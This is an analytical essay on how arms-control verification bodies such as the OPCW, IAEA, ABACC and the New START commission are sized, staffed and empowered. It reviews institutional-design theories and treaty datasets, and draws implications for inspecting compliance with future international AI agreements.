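# The size, membership and mandate of arms-control verification bodies, and what they imply for AI agreements

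## What a verification body consists of

In arms-control agreements, states promise to limit, reduce or give up particular weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have concluded such agreements on missiles and nuclear warheads since the early 1970s. Much larger groups of states have banned chemical weapons and undertaken to keep civil nuclear material out of bombs. A state that keeps its promise wants to know whether the others are keeping theirs, so most of these agreements include some arrangement for checking. A verification body is any such arrangement, standing or temporary, that gathers evidence on compliance, judges that evidence, or does both. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both a pair of delegations that meets twice a year in Geneva and an organisation with nearly every state in the world as a member and a permanent staff of inspectors.

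Anyone drafting an international agreement on advanced AI would face the same choices about who checks compliance and what they may look at. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses records of past arms-control treaties to sketch an inspectorate for AI.

### Four tasks

New START, a 2010 treaty that has since expired, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Monitoring is the gathering of data that bear on such an obligation, as when an American inspector counts the warheads on one missile at a Russian base. Verification is comparing that count with what Russia declared and what the treaty allows. If there is a discrepancy, somebody has to make a compliance judgement, deciding whether the cause is a clerical slip, a disputed reading of the text or a breach. Enforcement is whatever follows from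 that judgement, from a quiet request for correction to sanctions or withdrawal from the treaty.

Writers in the field use these terms less consistently. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, includes the political judgement on compliance in verification, though he concedes that people commonly use the word for data-gathering as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes verification as the process by which one country assesses another's compliance, which leaves no obvious place for an international organisation. A US government statement published by the Acronym Institute separates verification, compliance assessment and compliance enforcement. It is useful to keep all four tasks separate because treaties regularly assign them to different organs.

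Under the US–Russian treaties, all four stay with the two governments. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that no autonomous organisation collects the data or settles disputes; each side analyses the data it has and decides for itself whether the other is complying. The joint commission is a forum for discussion. *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists the powers of the New START version. It could resolve compliance questions and agree technical changes to the treaty's protocol, but it could not alter the parties' substantive rights and obligations. Resolving a question required both sides to agree, and if they could not, either could leave the treaty.

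Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors employed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gather the evidence. The organisation's governing body, the Executive Council, takes up concerns about compliance and can ask a state to put matters right. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the conference of all the parties can then suspend the state's rights and privileges on the Council's recommendation, and it must bring particularly grave cases to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works in a similar way. Its inspectors collect evidence, and its Board of Governors judges compliance and can refer a case to the United Nations. Even when the inspectors and the Board do their part, the United Nations may not act. In 2003 the Board reported North Korea's non-compliance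 to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and neither had acted on the report when Ifft wrote.

Inspectors have a narrow job. Ifft notes that an inspection team may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes visits less confrontational, and it also reflects that a sound judgement may need satellite images or other intelligence that the team in the field never sees. A report that inspectors found nothing wrong is therefore different from a judgement that the state is complying, which other people usually make.

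### Whose inspectors

States have three ways of supplying inspectors. In party-on-party inspection, each side sends its own officials to inspect the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To check compliance, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

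The alternative is institutional inspection, by an international organisation. The agreement may create that organisation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW, or use an existing one, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues call the delegated model. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, uses the IAEA, which dates from 1957. It obliges its members without nuclear weapons to conclude safeguards agreements with the agency. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, which checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons.

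Using an existing organisation saves the cost of founding a new one, but its authority may cover only part of the treaty. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OPCW and the test-ban organisation have authority over the whole of their treaties, whereas the parties to the NPT have to take many questions about the treaty to their own periodic review conferences.

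A verification body can also do without inspectors. The US–Soviet agreements of 1972 on missile defences and missile launchers relied only on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and similar tools, used without the other side's help. The two governments added only a commission where they could raise questions.

### Size, membership and mandate

Negotiators who set up a verification body choose its size (how many take part), its membership (which states, and how they get in) and its mandate (what it may examine, what it may conclude and to whom it reports). Size is more complicated than it sounds because a verification body has four circles of membership, which people often confuse.

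The broadest group in a verification body is usually the states that the agreement binds. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds 193 states, and each is automatically a member of the OPCW with one vote. But a state can be bound without being a member. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which the Security Council created to deal with Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, inspected only Iraq, and Iraq had no say in running it.

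The second group is the states with a seat on the governing body. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members: nine from Africa, nine from Asia, five from Eastern Europe, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean, ten from Western Europe and like-minded states, and one from a seat that rotates between Asia and Latin America. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page lists the criteria as fair geographical distribution, the importance of a country's chemical industry, and political and security interests. The IAEA's Board has grown from 23 members to 35 (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*), while all member states sit in its General Conference.

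Another feature of a verification body is the nationalities of its inspectors. When the parties to an agreement inspect each other, the inspectors always come from the other side. An international organisation has to recruit its inspectors, and a state may well have a seat on the governing body but no citizens among the inspectors, or citizens among the inspectors but no seat.

The fourth circle is the states that see the raw data, and it can be much smaller than the first. Ifft distinguishes information that an organisation publishes, such as the IAEA's data on nuclear reactors, from information that it shares only with members and information that it guards closely. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which has yet to enter into force, a network of seismic and other sensors feeds a data centre that serves all the signatories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by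 contrast, a state that declares a stockpile of chemical weapons has the right to keep its identity secret from the other parties.

A recommendation for a "small" verification body in a new agreement might mean few parties, a compact board over many parties, a modest staff, or tight control of the data. The New START commission was small at every level. The OPCW has many parties, a board with about a fifth as many members, and some data that hardly anyone sees. Evidence for one kind of small body does not support the others, and the number of participants affects agreement, cost and secrecy differently at each level.

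The mandate varies independently of all this. A major difference is whether inspectors check only correctness (what a state declared is true) or also completeness (it left nothing out). A list of ten plants can be accurate about all ten and still omit an eleventh. Mayhew and colleagues observe that US–Russian arms control has mostly concerned declared items, while safeguards on civil nuclear programmes must deal with undeclared ones. One way to find an omitted plant is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request.

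### Eight bodies compared

Two arrangements in the table do not verify any treaty. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is a forum for negotiating agreements, and the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), launched in 2014, studies how inspectors might one day check the dismantling of warheads. ABACC is the Brazilian–Argentine agency that applies nuclear safeguards in both countries. UNMOVIC and the New START commission no longer operate.

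| Body | Parties | Governing seats | Decision rule | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START commission | 2 | One delegation per party | Both must agree | Each party's own officials |
| ABACC | 2 | 4, two per country | Neither country has a majority | 98 in 2025 |
| UNMOVIC | Iraq alone under inspection | UN Security Council | Council vote, open to veto | The commission's own teams |
| IAEA | States with safeguards agreements | 35 | Vote of the Board | Agency staff; about 3,000 verification activities a year |
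| OPCW | 193 | 41 | Two-thirds on matters of substance | About 100, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
| CTBT Organization | Signatories; treaty not in force | Executive Council, once in force | No compliance votes before entry into force | None yet; a network designed for 337 monitoring facilities |
| Conference on Disarmament | None; it negotiates treaties | All members | Consensus | None |
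| IPNDV | None; states with and without nuclear weapons take part | No compliance organ | No compliance decisions | None |

ABACC reports 98 inspectors, 119 inspections and 75 facilities for 2025. It serves two countries but has about as many inspectors as the OPCW has for 193. The comparison is rough, since neither count shows how many days a year an inspector works, but it suggests that the number of parties is a poor guide to staff size. ABACC's governing commission has only four members. They must inform both governments of any anomaly in the accounts, according to ABACC, so the second and fourth circles are also confined to Argentina and Brazil.

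The column on decision rules leaves out a good deal, because the effect of a voting threshold depends on what happens when it isn't reached. Under a consensus rule, any member can block a decision by objecting. The OPCW's Council can outvote a minority, although the OPCW says that it has generally sought consensus in practice. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote to stop it.

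### Effectiveness and legitimacy

Three quantities describe how effective a verification body is: how likely it is to detect a violation, how long detection takes, and how often it leads to a false accusation.

Negotiators have never asked for certainty on the first two. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Americans and Soviets aimed to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Mayhew and colleagues describe the principle as detecting a significant violation "with acceptable probability", and add that each state decides for itself what counts as acceptable and significant before the parties settle the matter in negotiation. The answer depends on how much is at stake. Hiding a tenth of 4,000 warheads alters the balance far less than hiding a tenth of 100 when the other side also has few left. As a series of treaties reduces arsenals, a detection rate that was good enough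 for the first treaty may therefore be too low by the last.

A little arithmetic shows how the first two measures hang together. Suppose a state has *N* declared sites and cheats at *k* of them, and inspectors visit *n* sites at random each year and always recognise cheating when they see it. The chance of detection in any one year is then

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. With 100 sites, ten visits and one bad site, the chance is 10 per cent a year and the average wait is ten years. With five bad sites it rises to about 42 per cent, and the average wait falls to under two and a half years. But if the cheating happens at a site that is not on the list, *k* is zero and so is the chance of detection, however many visits the inspectors make. That is why completeness matters so much. Real inspectorates do better than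 random choice when they have good leads, and worse when the evidence is hard to read.

Even a verification body with low error rates can make more false accusations than correct ones if cheating is rare. Imagine 1,000 yearly reviews of states' conduct, in 20 of which the state is cheating. A body that catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest states will make 18 correct accusations and 49 false ones, so nearly three in four of its accusations will be wrong. Ifft recalls false alarms during the Cold War, when some people mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. A body can reduce false accusations by demanding stronger evidence before it accuses a state, but it will then generally miss more violations or take longer to find them.

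None of the three quantities is easy to observe, because undetected violations go unrecorded. Events sometimes provide the missing information. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 revealed that safeguards had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. The same difficulty limits what a body can honestly report. Ifft argues that it may know enough to say that a state has broken the rules, but should be careful about certifying that a state has kept them, since the inspectors may have gone to the wrong place or at the wrong time.

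Legitimacy, as distinct from accuracy, is the belief of those affected that a body has the right to make its findings, whether or not they like the result. Other governments can reject a correct finding because they think the accuser had made up its mind beforehand, and a wrong finding can be widely accepted. A body that detects violations reliably will therefore achieve little if the states that would have to respond do not accept what it finds. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when nobody found the weapons that Washington had alleged, Ifft concluded that most of the world would believe a respected international body over any single country. That is one observer's reading of one case, and the sources of legitimacy (who sits on the body, who staffs it, and how it handles secrets) need separate evidence.

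## How the number of members affects agreement, cost and secrecy

Two governments can check an arms agreement by sending officials to each other's bases. If the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did the same, each would have to receive teams from 192 others. Most theories about the size of verification bodies start from some version of this problem. They come mainly from political scientists who assume that states design institutions to serve their own interests. These theories are better at explaining why states choose a design than at showing whether it detects cheating.

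### Why large agreements tend to have one inspectorate

If every party to an agreement inspects every other, *n* parties need *n*(*n* − 1) inspection relationships, because A inspecting B is a separate job from B inspecting A. Two states need 2, the nine states with nuclear weapons would need 72, a group the size of the IAEA's 35-member Board would need 1,190, and the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 37,056. A single inspectorate that visits each party needs only *n* relationships, or 193 for the Convention. For two states, a central body would not reduce the number, which partly explains why Washington and Moscow never created one.

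The large figures are upper limits. Many parties to a big treaty have nothing worth inspecting, and few could staff inspections of 192 others. If only nine of the 193 had relevant facilities and all 192 other parties wanted to inspect each one, the total would fall to 9 × 192, or 1,728. Small states would probably rely on an ally's inspectors and have to take the ally's word for what they found. That is a reason to have a common inspectorate even when the total is low.

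*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) describes any international institution by five features. Membership is who belongs, and scope is which issues the rules cover. Centralisation is how far a single body carries out common tasks, such as collecting information or settling disputes. Control is who decides and by what vote, and flexibility is how easily members can adjust the rules or escape them in an emergency. Centralisation and control can vary separately. For example, states may have one agency carry out all their inspections and still keep a veto over what happens to the results.

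Koremenos and colleagues then offer sixteen conjectures about how states adapt these features to the problem they face, one of which is that centralisation increases with the number of actors. Part of the reasoning is that centralisation saves negotiation and duplicated work. It also helps states learn about cheating. When there are only two parties, the victim can retaliate by itself. In a large group, cooperation may hold only if everyone punishes a cheat, including states that the cheat did not harm, and those states must first hear about it. A central clearinghouse spreads the news with less effort than dozens of separate exchanges. For example, the International Coffee Organization pooled importing countries' reports of what exporting countries had shipped. Koremenos and colleagues add that large numbers and uncertainty make each other worse. Many states can in theory cooperate without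 any central body, but even slight doubt about who did what makes the arrangement fragile.

Members give up some individual control when they centralise. A further conjecture is that this control falls as numbers rise, because a large group in which everyone holds a veto will seldom decide anything. States that contribute most tend to demand a larger say in return, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did. Flexibility also falls as membership grows. The three researchers note that commodity agreements with forty or so members come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7, a group of seven rich countries. A large treaty on a fast-changing weapon could therefore be left with outdated inspection rules unless its members let a smaller body revise them.

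Koremenos and colleagues distinguish the number of actors whose behaviour matters, which negotiators have to take as given, from the membership, which they choose. They conjecture that a strong temptation to cheat favours a restricted membership. If one of three states keeps breaking an agreement, for example, the other two have to suspend their own cooperation each time to punish it. They also conjecture that disputes over who gains most favour a wider membership, because more members make more trades possible. Arms agreements often have both problems, and the conjectures then support opposite choices about how many members to admit. The researchers did not derive the conjectures formally, considered each with everything else held constant, and left the testing to case studies in the same journal issue.

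### When states delegate monitoring

Many large agreements have no inspectorate, so the number of members can't fully explain why some agreements have one. Dai (2002) argues in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that who does the monitoring depends largely on whether governments want to protect the people or states that a violation harms, and on whether those victims can easily detect the violation themselves. Detecting it means both noticing the effect and knowing who caused it. Together, these two factors produce four monitoring arrangements.

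| | Victims can easily detect a violation | Victims cannot easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments want to protect the victims | Victims alert their governments, which complain (world trade) | A treaty organisation monitors (nuclear safeguards, the International Monetary Fund) |
| Governments do not want to protect them | Victims and campaign groups monitor (human rights) | Campaign groups monitor (many environmental treaties) |

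An exporter that runs into an illegal trade barrier knows about it at once and has a strong reason to complain, so the trade system can do without inspectors. Dai takes this idea from research on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. Congress mostly waits for aggrieved citizens and interest groups to complain, because regular monitoring costs more. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, the potential victims are other states, whose governments care about cheating but notice no effects until the cheat tests a bomb. Dai notes that South Africa kept about twenty years of nuclear activity hidden from the public.

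When the victims of a violation would care about it but cannot see it, states can either monitor each other directly or pay an organisation to do it. Dai expects them to use an organisation as the number of parties grows, because it is more efficient. However, each state would prefer the others to pay. This is not a problem if a few states have so much at stake that they would fund the whole system themselves, which Dai thinks helped to establish nuclear safeguards. A large organisation may therefore depend on the money and interest of a few of its members.

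The same two questions have different answers for chemical stockpiles and chemical attacks. A secret stockpile has no visible effect, so inspectors are needed to find it. The victims of an attack know it happened, although they may be unable to prove who launched it. If a government gasses its own citizens, the case looks more like a human-rights violation in Dai's scheme, and the first evidence would probably come from victims and campaign groups. A body that must deal with both stockpiles and attacks therefore needs two quite different ways of gathering evidence.

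Dai warns against copying nuclear or chemical inspections into other fields without checking whether the incentives are similar, and does not claim that the arrangements states adopt are the ones that detect the most violations. The evidence is a set of brief cases chosen for breadth, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Within arms control, the Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory poorly. It has many parties, its potential victims are states, and a secret programme is very hard to see from outside, so by Dai's reasoning it should have a central inspectorate, but it has none. Dai's account also leaves out the harm that inspection may do to the state that admits the inspectors.

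### What inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman try to explain why rivals seldom agree to the outcome that an arms race would produce, even though doing so could in principle spare them the expense of the race. They propose that the reason is a conflict between transparency and security. An agreement must expose enough of a state's arming to assure the other side that the state is complying, but not so much that the exposure threatens its safety.

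Agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough transparency to assure the other side. An inspector who counts missiles at a base may also learn how the base is laid out, how well it is guarded and where to aim. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* mentions both kinds of harm, exposing other capabilities and exposing targets. A state may therefore refuse an inspection even though it is complying and would like to prove it.

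Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in very different settings, including Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power arms competition between the world wars, and the superpowers' Cold War negotiations. The main results of their mathematical model still hold when it is extended so that both sides may arm. In any single case, however, a refusal to admit inspectors is hard to interpret, because a state that is cheating and a state that fears attack can both give the same reason.

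The number of members has no simple effect on the risk of exposing secrets. In a two-party agreement nobody else receives the data, but the inspector is the rival, who sees all of it from the start. An international inspectorate can put its own staff between the two, but this creates more places from which secrets may leak. If each government receiving a confidential file had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the annual risk of a leak would be 1 per cent with one recipient, about 29 per cent with the 34 other members of a 35-seat board, and about 85 per cent with 192 other parties. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation supports restricting who reads the file, however many parties the treaty has.

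### How much the technology decides

States have accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants but not of satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces such differences to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look is more likely to reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is highly integrated.

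They compiled a dataset of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They judged distinguishability by physical appearance, how the technology is developed, how states deploy it and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. They judged integration by the range of uses and the cost of adoption. Because some technologies changed over time, the dataset contains 29 episodes, and they rated each episode high or low on each property.

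| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; satellites before 1970 | Agreements |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; long-range rockets before 1970 | Agreements in some cases, through a narrow scope, close inspection or both |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements in many cases, with no inspections or restricted ones |
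| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons; recent drones; satellites since 1970 | No working controls; the Biological Weapons Convention has severe verification problems |

The technologies that changed category are the best evidence, because the countries involved stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then shared boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that satellite surveillance also improved in these years, but they cite a 1971 estimate in which US intelligence stressed the growing differences between the missiles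 and space rockets themselves.

Reducing the number of parties isn't enough to secure an agreement when the technology makes adequate inspection intolerable, as happened with satellites. Early satellites were easy to tell apart, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it, and armed forces and businesses came to depend heavily on satellites. Three rounds of US–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, even though only two governments had to agree. The NPT, by contrast, has an inspectorate and includes most of the world's countries.

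When states can tolerate some inspection, they have found ways to limit what it reveals. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let its signatories inspect one another but restricted when and where. In 1967, during the NPT negotiations, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage against the nuclear industry. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials mentioned no danger beyond that industry and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that Bonn was not building a bomb. Nuclear plants are separate from a country's military forces, so inspectors there learn little about anything else.

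The dataset is a limited test because Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves and the most favourable category has only two episodes. They treat several cases as neutral because other causes were at work, and they count the Biological Weapons Convention in their favour because states could not verify it. That is a fair reading of the convention, but it makes their prediction harder to refute, since either a missing agreement or an unverifiable one would confirm it. Politics also matters. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman later argued that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and they suggest that states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities.

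### Getting a decision from many members

A verification body also has to make decisions, such as approving a budget, a new inspection method or a finding. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.98, independently of the others. Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes only if every member accepts it, so in a body of n members it passes with probability 0.98ⁿ. The first column of figures below gives this probability. The other two columns assume that each member accepts with a probability of only 0.60, but that a majority decides.

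| Members | Consensus (each accepts at 0.98) | Simple majority (each accepts at 0.60) | Two-thirds majority (each accepts at 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 35 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 65 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 193 | 0.02 | Above 0.99 | 0.03 |

A large group that decides by consensus will often deadlock even when nearly all its members are willing to agree. For an even chance of agreement among 193 members, each would have to accept 99.6 per cent of proposals. With voting, the effect of size depends on whether typical support is above or below the threshold. At 60 per cent support, adding members makes a simple majority almost certain and a two-thirds majority very unlikely. At 98 per cent support, both majorities are very likely in any group of nine or more. A large governing body that needs a two-thirds majority can therefore handle routine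 business well but still fail to decide questions that split its members.

States form blocs and bargain with each other, so their decisions are not independent. If 193 members voted as five blocs, each with a 0.98 probability of accepting, consensus would succeed about nine times in ten. Bargaining can raise the chance of agreement, because a majority can win over a reluctant member with a concession on another issue, but a member that knows its consent is essential can hold out for a larger concession. Drafters also weaken a text until nobody objects, so a body may reach consensus regularly but achieve very little.

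Independence is least plausible in a dispute about compliance, because the accused state is usually a member and will almost certainly reject a finding against itself. Under a consensus rule, the chance of any finding is therefore also close to zero, whether the body has 193 members or only two, like the commission that looks best in the table's first column. A body that votes can outvote the accused, but if the threshold is two-thirds, the accused state's friends must hold no more than a third of the seats.

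Koremenos and colleagues suggest that states keep vetoes because they dislike risk and want protection against decisions they cannot foresee. They expect each state's control over decisions to increase with uncertainty about an agreement's consequences and to decrease with the number of members. A large group negotiating about a poorly understood weapon will therefore face pressure both to keep vetoes and to give them up.

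### Starting small or starting broad

If large groups find it hard to agree on anything demanding, perhaps a few committed states should start and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that an agreement which admits states in order of their willingness to cooperate will often be deeper at every stage than one which includes every state from the start. A deeper agreement is one that makes its members depart further from what they would otherwise have done.

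An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Five states must set a single annual number of inspections that applies to all of them, and they prefer 9, 8, 6, 3 and 1. If all five decide by majority vote, the middle preference wins and the number is 6. If the three states that want the most inspections start alone, the middle preference is 8. The other two may join later and want fewer inspections, but if changing the number takes four votes out of five, the states that prefer 9 and 8 can block the change. Under a simple majority, the newcomers and the founder that prefers 6 could lower the number to 6. The benefit of starting small therefore depends on a voting rule that protects the number the founders agreed on.

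It also depends on the reluctant states eventually joining. In trade, a club of willing countries gains from cooperating even if others stay out. But an arms agreement may be worth little without the state that everyone fears, and the members may be unwilling to limit themselves while that state does not. The three keenest states in the example could end up with eight inspections a year of one another and none of the country they were worried about.

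Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that breadth and depth conflict only if all members must adopt the same policy. In the example, each state could instead commit to its own number of inspections, and the state that wants one would no longer lower the number for the state that wants nine. The NPT works somewhat like this, since it requires safeguards only for members without nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine the five members it recognises as nuclear-weapon states accepting a single rule for everyone.

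His reply fits some arms agreements better than others. Ceilings on warheads and the frequency of inspections can vary from state to state, but a ban cannot vary much without ceasing to be a ban. A state allowed to keep a few chemical weapons is a danger to all the states that are not. Unequal obligations can also cause resentment, which may reduce the body's legitimacy even if it gains members.

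Formal membership may be a poor measure of how many states do the bargaining. Kahler argued in *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992) that great powers often led the large post-war institutions by cooperating in small groups within them. Koremenos and colleagues allow for this by counting unequal power as part of "number", since many states may have an interest in an issue while only a few drive it. A core group can prepare a deal that the full membership could not have drafted, but it still has to get the deal adopted. In a forum that works by consensus, such as the 65-member Conference on Disarmament, a single state outside the core can block it.

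## What datasets of arms-control agreements show

If many states find it easier to share an inspectorate than to inspect one another, the texts of past agreements should show it. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden has built a database that can be used to check this. *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database, which starts in 1817 and consists of four datasets: one on the agreements, one on the weapons and facilities they cover, one on verification, and one on how agreements relate to each other. The Centre released it with a codebook in 2024 and added more agreements in June 2025.

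The verification dataset divides agreements into "verified compliance mechanisms". Each mechanism is in effect one provision for checking an obligation, so a treaty with several kinds of inspection appears several times. The coders recorded who inspects, whether inspectors can access a whole area or only particular items, and what the inspection is for, such as checking an initial declaration or following up a challenge.

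### Who inspects in small and large agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre held a two-day online research sprint on arms control and AI governance in April 2026. More than 20 teams took part, according to its *AMC Data* page. One team's paper, *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), sorts 99 verification mechanisms dating from 1959 to 2015 by type of inspector and by whether the agreement had two parties or more than two.

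| | Two-party agreements | Agreements with more parties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 | 20 |
| An institution inspects | 3 | 18 (10 by a body the agreement created, 8 by an existing body) |
| Total mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

Institutional inspection makes up 47 per cent of the mechanisms in the larger agreements and 5 per cent in the two-party ones. Two states rarely choose to share an inspectorate, though Brazil and Argentina do.

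This supports the theory only in part, because the parties still do slightly more than half of the inspecting in the larger agreements. That category also combines the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, whose 22 original signatories inspected one another, with treaties that nearly every state has joined. A two-way split therefore can't show whether states switch to an institution at five parties, at fifty or never. Chennery and colleagues call the number of sides the dominant predictor of the type of inspection, but the table doesn't hold the type of weapon constant, so it can't show which of the two matters more.

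The number of agreements that the 99 mechanisms come from is uncertain. Chennery and colleagues give 31, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who analysed the same mechanisms at the sprint, give 33. Neither explains its count. Perhaps one team counted a protocol or a follow-on agreement separately. The percentages are unaffected, but anyone reusing the totals should first check them against the codebook and the data.

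Institutions and parties also inspect differently. Institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms. If each of these is a separate entry in the table, 43 per cent of institutional mechanisms allow challenges, compared with 5 per cent of party-on-party ones. Institutional inspectors more often have access to a whole area, while party-on-party inspections focus on individual items. Their different tasks probably explain much of this, since inspectors looking for an undeclared plant have to search an area, while those counting warheads need a close look at one missile.

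Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report continuously, eight to nine times as often as treaty parties inspecting each other. The data include only 21 institutional mechanisms, so small changes in classification could shift this ratio substantially. For example, if two of the 78 party-on-party mechanisms used remote monitoring, reclassifying a third as using it would cut the ratio by a third. Cameras also suit the IAEA's job of watching declared nuclear material in fixed places, regardless of how many members the agency has.

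They also report that all ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means, and all seven forbidding concealment, are in two-party agreements. This needs checking, because Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which has more than two parties, forbids both. The data must either omit that treaty or classify the article differently. A missing clause is also weak evidence about practice, because states can usually monitor each other from a distance without explicit permission, and most treaties do not mention such monitoring, as Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) point out in *Information & International Agreements*.

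### Scoring the strength of verification

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) is another sprint team's attempt to score the strength of an agreement's verification from 0 to 100. The score combines six factors: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections happen automatically or can be delayed or refused, provisions on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

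START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54), all between Washington and Moscow, have the highest scores. The multilateral 2015 nuclear deal with Iran follows at 49. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly over each other's territory, scores 36, the Biological Weapons Convention 19 and the Seabed Treaty 14. Agreements on high-risk weapons average about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. Wan and colleagues conclude that multilateral settings produce weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

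That conclusion depends heavily on how the score is weighted. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have a weight of 2 each, and automatic triggers and phase coverage have 1.5 each. The independence of inspectors and national technical means count for less, because the team regards them as institutional features that do not directly verify anything. In an invented example, a two-party treaty rates 0.9 out of 1 for its number of mechanisms and 0.2 for independence, while a treaty with an international inspectorate rates 0.2 and 0.9. If these two ingredients have equal weight, both treaties score 55 out of 100. If the number of mechanisms counts twice as much as independence, the two-party treaty scores 67 and the other 43.

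The number of mechanisms is a doubtful measure of strength, even before weighting. A broad right to inspect any relevant site could count as one mechanism, while ten narrow kinds of visit could count as ten. Wan and colleagues published a tool that lets users change the weights, and a ranking that held under most reasonable choices would be more convincing. They argue that the high scores arose because the United States and the Soviet Union had equal incentives and equal capacity to demand rigorous checks from each other, which many pairs of states would lack.

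*21st Century Trust Issues* (Moheb, 2021), an undergraduate thesis that counted the verification methods in agreements from 1925 to 2010, reached a different result. Comparing only the number of parties with the number of methods gave contradictory results, but among multilateral agreements, those with more parties tended to use more methods. This and the earlier finding could both be true, since verification might be weaker in multilateral agreements than in bilateral ones but become more varied as membership grows. However, an agreement that uses many methods may still have weak verification.

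### What happened after the agreements

None of these measures shows whether verification worked. A few researchers have compared how agreements were designed with what happened afterwards, but each studied a different outcome.

In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) analysed 19 agreements or groups of agreements since 1918 that limited non-nuclear forces or fortifications in Europe. He rated each from 0 to 9 for delegation, meaning how much the states handed over to a treaty body or international organisation. He also rated the success of each, mainly by how long it lasted and whether the parties went to war over the matter it was supposed to settle. The analysis first appeared in the journal *Global Governance*.

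Delegation accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in success. Excluding one case, the Minsk agreements on Ukraine, would raise that figure to about 27 per cent. Lippert sees no good reason to exclude the case, but the difference shows how much one failure can affect the result in such a small sample.

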